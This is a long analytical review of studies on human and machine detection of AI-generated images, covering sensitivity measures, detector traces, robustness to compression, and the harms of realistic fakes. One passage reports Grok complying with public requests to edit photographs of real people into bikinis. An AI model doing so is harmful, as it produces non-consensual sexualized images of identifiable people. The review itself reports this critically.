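The share of generated images that people recognize is a poor measure of skill, since someone who calls every picture AI-generated will recognize all of them. Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, from bias, the tendency to prefer one answer. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity ($d'$) and bias ($c$):

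$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated images that a viewer calls AI-generated, and $F$ is the share of photographs that the viewer calls AI-generated. $Z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $Z(0.5) = 0$ and $Z(0.84) \approx 1$. A $d'$ of 0 means the viewer calls both kinds of image AI-generated equally often. A positive $c$ means the viewer leans towards answering "real".

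Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people with no time limit. They randomly assigned each person to either everyday scenes or "special" scenes, such as wars, disasters and political events. On everyday scenes, participants were right about 80.05% of photographs and 58.29% of generated images, so $F = 0.1995$, $H = 0.5829$ and

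$$d' = 0.209 - (-0.843) \approx 1.05$$

On special scenes, they were right about 79.40% of photographs and 39.64% of generated images, which gives

$$d' = -0.263 - (-0.820) \approx 0.56$$

Accuracy on photographs was almost the same in both groups, but sensitivity was about half as high for special scenes. Despite a sensitivity below 50%, participants who saw special scenes could still tell generated images from photographs to some extent, since they called 39.64% of generated images AI-generated but only 20.6% of photographs.

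Both groups leaned towards answering "real", with a bias ($c$) of 0.32 for everyday scenes and 0.54 for special ones, so they made more mistakes on generated images than on photographs. The bias hardly affected their overall accuracy, which was 69.2% for everyday scenes and 59.5% for special ones. Unbiased viewers with the same sensitivity would have scored about 70% and 61%.

When unsure, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the special group said they preferred to answer "AI-generated". Li and colleagues see this as a crisis of trust in images, but in their actual answers participants tended to judge images to be photographs.

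The percentages also combine very different conditions. A third of the images were untouched, a third had passed through messaging and social media apps two to six times, and the rest were scans or photographs of printed or displayed copies. Participants took the test twice, before and after seeing a few examples. The table gives $d'$ for the first test, calculated from the published percentages.

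| Condition | Everyday scenes | Special scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| Shared through apps | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Scanned or photographed again | 0.77 | −0.16 |

For special scenes shared through apps, participants labeled 23.3% of generated images and 20.9% of photographs as AI-generated. They could barely tell the two apart, even with unlimited viewing time. But each participant saw only 20 photographs and 20 generated images in each condition, so a different selection could give a different result.

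Li and colleagues also tested 17 detectors and ten vision-language models on a larger set of images. The best detector was right 89.6% of the time, and the best vision-language model, GPT-4o, was right 84.1% of the time. Some detectors were much less reliable on shared images. SAFE, for example, recognized 98.3% of untouched generated images but only 0.9% after they were shared.

### Why results range from 54% to 85%

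*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports the lowest accuracy, 53.76%, from an online test with 165 users and 120 pictures of people. The real pictures came from a collection of captioned web images, and Midjourney v7 generated the others from the captions. The standard error was about 1 point, so users did slightly better than chance and the paper's title is a little too strong. Some users were probably better than others. With 20 images per test, scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points if everyone had guessed, but the actual figure was 14.

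The highest accuracy comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, half of them photographs and the rest generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. They were right 85.2% of the time on average. Among people using phones, accuracy was 79.9% on the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.3% on the Imagen 3 portraits.

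Other studies fall in between. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who played Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz. Players were right 62% of the time. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), their error rate was highest, at 55%, for images made by GANs, even though GANs are an older kind of generator. An earlier test, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), used generated images only from Midjourney.

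The table compares the studies that allow an estimate of $d'$. The figures for Li and colleagues come from the first test with untouched images. The separate percentages for Kim and Kim are estimates based on their results for each device and generator.

| Study | Generated images recognized | Photographs recognized | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | 55.8% | 66.9% | 0.58 |
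| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 74% | 1.35 |
| Li and colleagues, everyday scenes | 64.9% | 81.7% | 1.28 |
| Li and colleagues, special scenes | 46.2% | 84.2% | 0.91 |
| Pavão | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.19 |
| Kim and Kim | about 85% | about 86% | about 2.1 |

One likely reason for the large gap between Pavão's results and Kim and Kim's is how they selected images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic images, because many of the others still looked artificial. Kim and Kim had each generator write a prompt to recreate a real portrait and then used that prompt to make the test image, and they don't mention selecting images by hand. Better generators alone can't explain the gap, since both studies used models available in 2025.

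But the two tests also used different generators and different kinds of photographs. Kim and Kim took all their real portraits from one collection of faces, which may have made them easier to recognize. Before the test, their participants also practiced on four portraits and learned the right answers for those.

### What hand-picking does

To measure the effect of selection more directly, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the generated images selected for their main experiment and made at least 11 new images from each prompt, 482 in all, without discarding any. The selected image was harder to recognize as generated than 84% of the new ones. For 35 of the 39 prompts, it was harder to recognize than the average new image.

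The effect was largest for the most deceptive images. Where only 30% to 50% of participants had recognized the selected image as generated, accuracy on the new images was 31 percentage points higher. This probably overstates what a person can achieve by picking images by eye, because the researchers grouped the images by participants' accuracy, which nobody knew when choosing them.

The prompt also affected how convincing the images were. A prompt for a portrait of a blond American faculty member tended to produce convincing images, while one for a Persian astronaut with her husband and two toddlers usually produced images that people easily recognized as generated.

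Selection is powerful because a single good image is enough. Suppose one in five of a model's images would fool most viewers. The chance of getting at least one such image in 12 attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 93\%$$

A user who can recognize the best image will therefore nearly always have a convincing one, even though 80% of the model's output is unconvincing. Random samples are needed to judge a model's usual output, because hand-picked images show only what it can produce at its best.

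Pavão defends hand-picking images by arguing that people who share generated pictures usually choose the most realistic one. That is a good reason to test selected images, but the resulting accuracy depends on both the model and the person choosing. Pavão's 54% is therefore not evidence that a typical Midjourney image passes for a photograph.

Even the 76% accuracy that Kamali and colleagues reported for generated images is lower than it would have been for random output from the same models. This is because they chose convincing images for the test and excluded from the analysis 68 images that more than 90% of participants had correctly identified as generated.

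### Newer models

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults recognized about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.

Das describes the 54% as close to chance. That is right if the same people also called about half of the photographs AI-generated. If they called only 20% of them AI-generated, $d'$ would be about 0.94, which is well above chance. The decline is easier to interpret. If the same people judged both groups of images alongside the same photographs, $F$ is the same for both and cancels out, so sensitivity fell by

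$$Z(0.71) - Z(0.54) \approx 0.45$$

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that people often do no better than chance at recognizing deepfakes. An expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that distorted fingers and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared. Qwen-Image-Bench's results suggest that this claim is overstated, at least for difficult prompts, since its judge gave most images failing marks for anatomy.

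Detailed experiments lag behind the newest generators. Kim and Kim's images date from July 2025, long before the GPT-Image-2.5 models that led the rankings in late 2026. Images from those models may well be harder to recognize as generated.

### What gives an image away

Kamali and colleagues sort the visible errors in generated pictures of people into five types:

- **Anatomical:** extra fingers, an overlong neck or merged bodies.
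- **Stylistic:** waxy skin, film-like lighting or parts that look pasted together.
- **Functional:** slack guitar strings, garbled lettering or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.
- **Physical:** shadows that point in different directions or a reflection that does not match.
- **Sociocultural:** unlikely behavior, such as wearing bathing suits to a funeral.

Viewers seem to look at bodies first and often overlook objects. Participants mentioned anatomy in 61% of their comments and functional errors in only 21%. When the researchers examined the 218 harder images themselves, they found functional errors in 59% and anatomical errors in 51%. The comparison is rough because the comments were not limited to those 218 images. Only 54% of answers were correct for one picture in which the only clear clues were irregular patterns on a shirt and a misshapen tennis racket with slack strings.

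Extra viewing time helped most with functional errors. Viewing times were assigned at random, so the improvement is not simply due to careful people taking longer. Participants recognized one image as generated 27% of the time after one second and 70% after 20 seconds. For photographs, accuracy stopped improving after about five seconds, perhaps because photographs rarely contain anything that proves they are real.

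Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to recognize as generated, but their averages only partly support this. Participants recognized 72.7% of generated portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, the most complex scenes. The difference is clearer in the tenth of generated images that were hardest to recognize, which included about 16% of portraits and 3% of posed groups.

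Images without people can be just as deceptive. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 adults images of landscapes, buildings and interiors in April 2025. The participants recognized 63.7% of the generated images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. Each of the five models supplied five images, so the average for the other four was about 72%. Because FLUX.1-dev supplied only five images, one or two very convincing ones could account for much of its result.

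### Who does better

In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy fell with age by about 0.6 points per year among people using phones and 0.2 points among those using computers, or about 24 and 9 points over 40 years. Participants were not randomly assigned a device, so the screen itself may not explain this difference, and few older people used computers. Högemann and colleagues also found that older participants did worse, but they found no significant effect of education, gender or experience with AI tools.

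More confident people tended to be more accurate in Kim and Kim's study, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users. But confident people can do better than others and still overestimate themselves. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports overconfidence in a test of 125 people, including 36 with exceptional face-recognition ability.

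General visual ability may matter more than knowledge of AI. In a study described in Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), people who were better at distinguishing similar-looking objects were also better at recognizing generated faces. Professional experience seems to help less. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, whose initial accuracy was about 70%, no better than the general public's on similar images.

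### When generated faces look more real than real ones

Hyperrealism occurs when people judge generated faces to be real more often than they do real faces. $H$ is then smaller than $F$, so $d'$ is negative. Kim and Kim cite earlier research that found hyperrealism in some generated faces, especially white ones.

Suppose viewers judge 60% of generated faces and 50% of photographs to be real. They are right about 40% of the generated faces and 50% of the photographs, an average of 45%. If they reversed every answer, they would be right 55% of the time. Viewers therefore respond to a real difference between hyperrealistic faces and photographs, but they mistake it for a sign that the generated faces are real.

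A likely cause is that generators produce faces close to the average of their training data. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable. A viewer who expects fake faces to look strange may mistake a very ordinary generated face for a real one, or a real face with an unusual feature for a fake.

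Generated portraits do not generally look more real than photographs. Kim and Kim's participants called about 86% of the photographs real but only about 15% of the generated portraits. In Kamali and colleagues' study, viewers called the most deceptive generated image real 68% of the time, compared with 74% for the average photograph. Some photographs scored far below that average, so a generated image can easily look more real than a particular photograph.

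The effect may not be limited to faces. When Li and colleagues used special scenes that they had scanned or photographed again, participants in the first test called 71% of the generated images real, compared with 65% of the photographs. This evidence is weak because the number of images was small.

### Whether training helps

Training can help, but it often makes people more suspicious of real pictures. Högemann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which accuracy on faces was 48.2% without training and 59% with it. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which training raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on GAN faces but lowered it by 5 on real ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would rise by about 7.5 points. They also report that written checklists without example pictures produced no significant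 improvement.

In a separate experiment, the intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation on the five types of error, and then judged 40 more. Some saw set A first and the others saw set B first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of training. The paper reports an overall gain of 9 points, mainly from a 14-point improvement on photographs.

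Its own figures suggest a smaller gain. The table shows the average accuracy implied by its regression results.

| Order | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A first | 72% (set A) | 73% (set B) |
| Set B first | 68% (set B) | 78% (set A) |

The published figure of 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements, (78 − 68) − (73 − 72). Training should have improved both groups, so this subtraction removes its effect, and what remains mostly reflects set A being easier. Averaging the two improvements instead cancels out the difference between the sets and gives (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for generated images and 3 for photographs, the reverse of the paper's emphasis.

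Other results in the paper fit the smaller figure. Analysts improved by 9.2, 5.4 or 2.0 points depending on their experience with digital forensics, and the overall $d'$ rose by a statistically significant 0.36. Training therefore probably helped, without making the analysts worse at recognizing photographs. But every analyst received the training, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

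The study by Li and colleagues also lacked an untrained group for comparison. After participants had seen a few examples, their accuracy rose from 42% to 56% on generated images and from 78% to 82% on photographs.

In 2026, researchers at Australian National University taught people to judge a face as a whole by the six qualities Macdonald lists, instead of looking for errors that the next generator might not make. According to Macdonald, participants' ability to recognize generated faces nearly doubled, and Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports "near-perfect accuracy" in some cases. If the doubling refers to accuracy on a balanced mixture of real and generated faces, untrained participants must have started at about 50% or lower. Such a large gain is plausible if they had previously taken average looks as a sign that a face was real,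 since they would only have needed to reverse that judgment. The method may work less well when someone prompts for an asymmetrical or distinctive face, and it doesn't help with landscapes or buildings.

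## Whether machines can still detect generated images

Programs can still detect many generated images, including some that most people mistake for photographs. But detectors usually fail on images from new generators until someone retrains them, and ordinary compression or resizing often removes the evidence they rely on.

Images that fool people do not always fool detectors, which can use statistical traces that people cannot see. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports that people recognized 48.5% of images from Google's Nano Banana Pro as generated, while UnivFD, a detector from 2023, recognized none. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new detector, MAFDNet, trained partly on images from the same generator. MAFDNet was right 91.4% of the time on a mixture of other Nano Banana Pro images and photographs.

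### Traces of enlargement

Many generators work on a small grid and enlarge it inside the network. One way to double a row of $N$ pixels is to insert a zero after each pixel and let later layers fill the gaps. If $X[k]$ is the strength and phase of frequency $k$ in the original row, the doubled row has

$$Y[k] = X[k \bmod N], \qquad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1$$

Every frequency now also appears as a false copy at another frequency. If the later layers don't remove the copy completely, a faint, regular pattern remains. Repeating each pixel leaves a similar trace. For example, the row 10, 14, 12 becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 12, 12, so every other difference between neighbors is zero.

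MAFDNet looks for such patterns in several ways. For example, it halves an image, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original, which isolates the detail that resizing cannot restore. The full detector was right 88.5% of the time across 26 generators, compared with 81.3% without this step and 70.6% when it used only the frequency spectrum. Frequency patterns alone are therefore a fairly weak way to detect images from recent generators. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) found traces outside the fine detail as well, since images regenerated by a diffusion model differed from the originals even at the lowest frequencies.

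### Traces of decoders and tokenizers

A latent diffusion model's picture comes out of a decoder, so it is already close to something the decoder can produce. Passing it through the same autoencoder again changes it very little, while a photograph changes more. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured the change with DINOv3 embeddings:

$$s(v) = -\log\big(1 - \cos(\phi(v), \phi(R(v)))\big)$$

Here $R(v)$ is the copy of image $v$ that the autoencoder returns, $\phi$ gives an image's embedding, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A cosine of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6 and a cosine of 0.9 gives 2.3. The higher the score, the more likely the image came from that decoder.

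With the threshold set to flag 5% of photographs by mistake, this score caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when Pandey used each version's exact decoder. With nearly identical decoders, it caught only 7% to 42%. A small update to a decoder can therefore cause a detector that relies on the old one to miss most generated images.

Models that use a fixed list of codes can leave another kind of trace. When a tokenizer encodes a photograph, the embedding of each patch usually lies some distance from the nearest code. *D³QE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) detects autoregressive images from this rounding error and from how often each code occurs, since both differ between photographs and generated images. *REAR* (2025) reports that autoregressive models also produce token sequences that the tokenizer decodes badly. This may leave further errors, but the paper's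 training method reduces the problem, so better training might weaken that trace.

Diffusion and autoregressive images therefore differ in some traces but share others. Parti and Muse should leave traces of their codes, while Imagen works on pixels and has neither a list of codes nor an autoencoder to test against, though all three models enlarge their images. These are predictions from the models' designs, since none of the benchmarks below includes them.

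Recent results do not show that either autoregressive or diffusion models are easier to detect. MAFDNet was right 97.5% of the time on GLM-Image and 87.8% on Janus-Pro, which are autoregressive, and 91.4% on Z-Image-Turbo and 79.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which are diffusion models. Generators that share a decoder can also differ in how easy they are to detect. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) found Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev, although all three use the same autoencoder.

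### The best possible detector

There is a limit to what any detector can achieve. Suppose a detector calls an image generated whenever it belongs to some set $A$. With equal numbers of generated images and photographs, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{gen}}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - P_{\text{real}}(A)] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[P_{\text{gen}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A)]$$

where $P_{\text{gen}}(A)$ is the share of generated images that fall in $A$ and $P_{\text{real}}(A)$ is the share of photographs that do. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that $P_{\text{gen}}(A) - P_{\text{real}}(A)$ can take for any choice of $A$. The best possible detector is therefore right with probability

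$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If TV is 0.2, no detector can be right more than 60% of the time. For example, suppose 30% of generated images and 10% of photographs contain a certain pattern, and the images do not otherwise differ. A detector that flags the pattern is right about 30% of generated images and 90% of photographs, an average of 60%.

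This limit applies to single images. If an account posts 25 independent images that are either all generated or all photographs, a detector can count how many contain the pattern. If it classifies the images as generated when at least five contain the pattern, it is right about 91% of the time.

Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) between real images and an actual generator's images, because that would require knowing both distributions in full. But a detector with accuracy $a$ implies that TV is at least $2a - 1$, apart from sampling error. MAFDNet's 88.5% accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.77 for the images in its test. A detector's failure doesn't put an upper limit on TV, because a better detector might succeed.

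A low FID doesn't imply a small total variation distance (TV). The FID formula gives zero when comparing a fair coin toss between −1 and 1 with a standard bell curve, but the TV between them is 1. A value drawn from the bell curve has zero probability of being exactly −1 or 1, so a detector that checks for those two values is always right. Gushchin and colleagues similarly caution that low-level traces may still separate the generated images from the photographs in their hardest test set, even though they chose the two to have similar content and quality.

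Human accuracy near 50% doesn't imply a small TV either. If a generator made every color value an even number, viewers would not notice, but a program could identify its images almost perfectly. Human accuracy, like any detector's, gives only a lower bound on TV, and at 50% that bound is 0.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, found that generated images were harder to detect when the image collection was either very simple or very complex. Generators learn simple images almost perfectly, and extreme variety hides their mistakes. Higher resolution often makes detection easier, but in *REALIS* the detectors missed more of the high-resolution images, perhaps because those images had different content.

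### Newer generators

Detectors that work almost perfectly on one generator can miss nearly all images from another. The table shows the share of generated images that each of five detectors caught in *Fleet* (2026), and the share of photographs each wrongly flagged. ProGAN is an early GAN, while NextStep and Nano Banana Pro are recent generators.

| Detector | ProGAN | NextStep | Nano Banana Pro | Photographs flagged |
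|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| PLM | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | about 0.2% |
| AIDE | 99.5% | 97.4% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| FreqNet | 100.0% | 99.3% | 57.6% | 25.0% |
| CLIPDetection | 98.8% | 87.1% | 56.6% | 24.2% |

Neither a generator's age nor its type fully explains the failures. All five detectors did well on NextStep, a recent generator. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), a detector called NPR caught 98.9% of images from ProGAN but only 8.4% from R3GAN, though both are GANs.

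Ding and colleagues tested 15 existing detectors on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector NPR scored 51.8%, although *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that it averaged 96.8% on an older test set. Retraining on 12,660 of the new images improved every detector and raised the best existing ones to 87.1%, just behind MAFDNet.

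These retrained detectors were trained on images from all 26 generators. MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 69.8% on DailyBench and 68.3% on Treasure-37, two collections gathered by other researchers. Its accuracy fell sharply even on images from generators in its training data.

| Generator | Accuracy on AIGI-26 | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 96.8% | 79.9% (DailyBench) |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.0% | 62.8% (DailyBench) |
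| Nano Banana Pro | 91.4% | 66.4% (Treasure-37) |
| Midjourney v7 | 84.7% | 57.6% (Treasure-37) |

By contrast, MAFDNet scored 81.6% on Qwen-Image-2512, which was not among its training generators. Having trained on a generator apparently matters less than having trained on the collection the images come from. On Treasure-37, much of the problem was that MAFDNet wrongly flagged 47% of the photographs as generated. It may also have learned something about how the researchers gathered its training images. They took the output of five generators from an existing collection, and all five are among its seven best results.

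Other benchmarks contain more obvious shortcuts. Pandey found that every photograph in Chameleon, a popular test set of images from the web, is 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program could score almost perfectly by checking the width. On another benchmark, Pandey's detector beat a rival by 4.4 points when the photographs were shrunk to match the generated images, but lost by 9.7 points when the photographs were cropped instead.

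Gushchin and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by generating images from descriptions of real photographs and applying the same filters to both. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random photograph, so 0.5 is chance. Their detectors, trained on images from 19 generators, averaged 0.865 on test images from generators seen in training and 0.853 on those from unseen generators. On a harder set, mostly of newer generators, the average fell to about 0.75. Part of that drop is deliberate, because the researchers chose images for this set that closely resembled photographs in content and quality.

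Newer generators are also harder to detect when a detector has trained on none of the generators it is tested on. FOX, the detector introduced in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), was right 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.3, but 76.3% on GPT-Image-2 and 72.9% on GPT-Image-1.5.

### After compression, resizing and reposting

Processing generated images and photographs in the same way can lower TV but never raise it, because a detector given the originals could apply the same processing itself. Compression and blur remove fine detail, which contains many of the traces of generation. MAFDNet's accuracy fell from about 88% to 60% after a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and to near chance after a blur twice as wide. The share of generated images that Pandey's trained detectors caught fell by 19 to 27 percentage points after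 a mild blur, or after one resize followed by saving as a JPEG. In *TextRich* (2026), a test on text-heavy GPT-Image-2 images, moderate JPEG compression reduced the share that NPR caught to nearly zero.

Online images often go through several such steps. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) says each repost can weaken the traces further, and Li and colleagues link online sharing to compression artifacts and lost detail. Gushchin and colleagues simulated this by applying one to five types of change in a row. The table gives the average AUC for the stronger detectors of each kind on their hardest images.

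| Kind of detector | Before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the researchers' own images | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| General vision-language models | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Existing detectors, not retrained | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Some of this processing was harsher than a typical photograph goes through. Almost half of the changes were at the two strongest of five levels, and three quarters of the images were also shrunk to between 30% and 80% of their original size. But in a separate test, even the mildest setting lowered average AUC from about 0.84 to 0.71, and the strongest lowered it to 0.68.

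After processing, most specialized detectors missed more generated images and mislabeled more photographs as generated. Vision-language models missed fewer generated images but mislabeled many more photographs, so a test that counted only the generated images they caught would have shown an improvement.

### People and machines on legal evidence

Tan and colleagues tested people and machines on pictures of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 photographs and had a model write a description of each. Each of six generators then made one image from every description, which gave 1,200 images with no hand-picking. Each of 136 people judged ten photographs and ten generated images, while four vision-language models judged all 1,400.

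| | Photographs recognized | Generated images recognized | Balanced accuracy | Nano Banana Pro images recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 78.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 76.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 32.4% | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32.2% | 66.1% | 1.5% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the first two columns, is the fairest comparison here because people saw equal numbers of photographs and generated images, while the models were given six generated images for every photograph. GPT-5.1's raw accuracy was only 41.9%, but its balanced accuracy was slightly better than people's. None of the four models ever called a photograph generated, and all of them missed a large share of the generated images.

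People called 48.5% of Nano Banana Pro's images generated, compared with 35.8% of photographs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The paper describes the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance, but people's balanced accuracy on that generator was about 56%, almost the same as the 57% of Gemini 3 Flash, the best model.

Three specialized detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the generated images. The detectors date from 2020 to 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well detectors trained on current generators would perform.

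Combining several models would have limited benefit because they made many of the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the generated images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People made different mistakes from the models. One person correctly rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models confidently called it real. But people also rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of ordinary creases and warping. A person and a model could correct some of each other's errors, though both groups were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

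### Whether greater realism makes detection harder

Newer generators are generally both more realistic and harder to detect, but they also differ from older ones in their decoders, resolution and training. No published study seems to have compared human ratings of realism with detector accuracy across many generators while controlling for these differences.

Gushchin and colleagues used three programs that predict human preferences to compare images made by 35 generators from the same prompts. A generator's average win rate had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the photorealism score that a vision-language model gave it. But win rate was a poor predictor of how easily a generator's images could be detected, as three of the newer generators show.

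| Generator | Average win rate | Average AUC of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo | 54.0% | 0.93 |
| Kandinsky 5 | 67.9% | 0.61 |
| HiDream-I1-Full | 80.6% | 0.83 |

The least preferred of the three was the easiest to detect, consistent with the claim, but the most preferred was much easier to detect than Kandinsky 5. However, the detectors were more likely to label attractive images as generated, including attractive photographs, so they caught more generated images but also mislabeled more photographs.

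*MiraGe* (2025) claims that more realistic images are harder to detect, citing a fall in detection accuracy from 97.5% to 93.9% and 93.5% across three generators as their CLIP scores rose. But CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt rather than how realistic it is, and accuracy on the last two generators differs by only 0.4 percentage points. For video, *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found signs of the same relationship in one generator but concluded that it does not hold in general.

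Whether a machine can detect generated images may depend on what it looks for. In the legal-evidence study, the generators whose images people found hardest to recognize as generated were also the hardest for the vision-language models, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across only six generators. For the best of the three specialized detectors, the correlation with human difficulty was 0.43, and that detector caught Nano Banana Pro's images more often than those of four other generators. This is weak evidence because the detector caught so few images overall, but the pattern makes sense. More realistic images have fewer odd shadows and misshapen objects for a model to find, but they can still contain invisible traces of generation.

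*RealGen* uses detectors' scores as a reward when training its generator, to make its images more realistic. Such training should make images harder for those detectors, and perhaps similar ones, to recognize, but a detector that relies on other traces may still recognize them. People can also alter finished images to avoid detection, so a detector's accuracy on unaltered images probably overstates its accuracy on altered ones.

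## Why greater realism raises the stakes for detection

As generated images become more realistic, viewers learn less by looking at them, so more depends on other ways of identifying them. The argument has four premises:

1. People treat photographs as evidence.
2. Convincing fakes are cheap.
3. Viewers cannot reliably tell such fakes from photographs unaided.
4. False beliefs therefore spread, and people act on them, unless something else identifies the fakes.

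The argument that greater realism raises the stakes for detection is strongest where someone has to make a decision based on a picture, such as an insurer deciding whether to pay for a dented car. It is weaker for political rumors, many of which spread without a convincing picture, and it doesn't account for the main harm of sexual images of real people.

### Evidence for the premises

In *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), its analysis of a labeling bill, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee says recordings and still images can be "powerful evidence of the truth". People may give photographs too much weight. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012), Newman, Garry and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe a claim, such as that a certain celebrity was alive, when it appeared beside a photograph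 of the person, even though the photograph gave no evidence that the claim was true.

People also act on pictures. In December 2025, BBC News reported that a picture on social media, probably made or altered with AI, seemed to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, after a small earthquake. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains while it inspected the bridge. The bridge was undamaged, but the stoppage delayed 32 trains.

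Google charged developers about four cents per image for its first Nano Banana model in August 2025, so a dozen attempts at a convincing picture cost less than 50 cents. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents that AppZen, an expense-checking company, found that September, compared with none a year earlier. That figure excludes any fakes that AppZen missed.

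The third premise holds for the best synthetic images but not for all synthetic images. In the study by Tan and colleagues, for example, people did only slightly better than chance on images from Nano Banana Pro but did better on images from other generators.

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) links a flood of false content online to generators becoming more realistic and accessible, but a legislative summary can't separate the effect of realism from that of easier access. Exposing a fake doesn't always require a detector, as Network Rail showed by inspecting the bridge. But inspections are slow and expensive, and nobody can inspect the scene of every picture.

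### Harm without deception

Sexual images of real people can do harm even if every viewer knows they are fake. In January 2026, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes by users of the social network X to have xAI's Grok edit photographs of people so that they appeared in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases. The users made their requests in public, so many viewers must have known where the pictures came from without needing a detector or a label.

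This is why the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, rather than only requiring labels. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers only realistic depictions. An image counts as realistic if it shows the person's face or body credibly, even if the setting is implausible. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban. Greater realism also matters here, but for making the violation worse rather than for deceiving anyone.

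### Three objections

One objection is that deception doesn't require photorealistic synthetic images, since a crude edit or a real photograph with a false caption can also mislead people. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak et al., 2024) examined images that fact-checkers had investigated and found that AI-generated ones were rare until early 2023 and then increased quickly, but remained less common than real images presented in a false context.

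This shows that better detection of generated images would leave much visual misinformation untouched. Even a perfect detector would pass a miscaptioned photograph, because the photograph is real. But generated images remove one of the usual ways to expose a lie. Fact-checkers can often find the original of a miscaptioned photograph, with its true date and place, but they can't do this for a newly generated image because no original exists.

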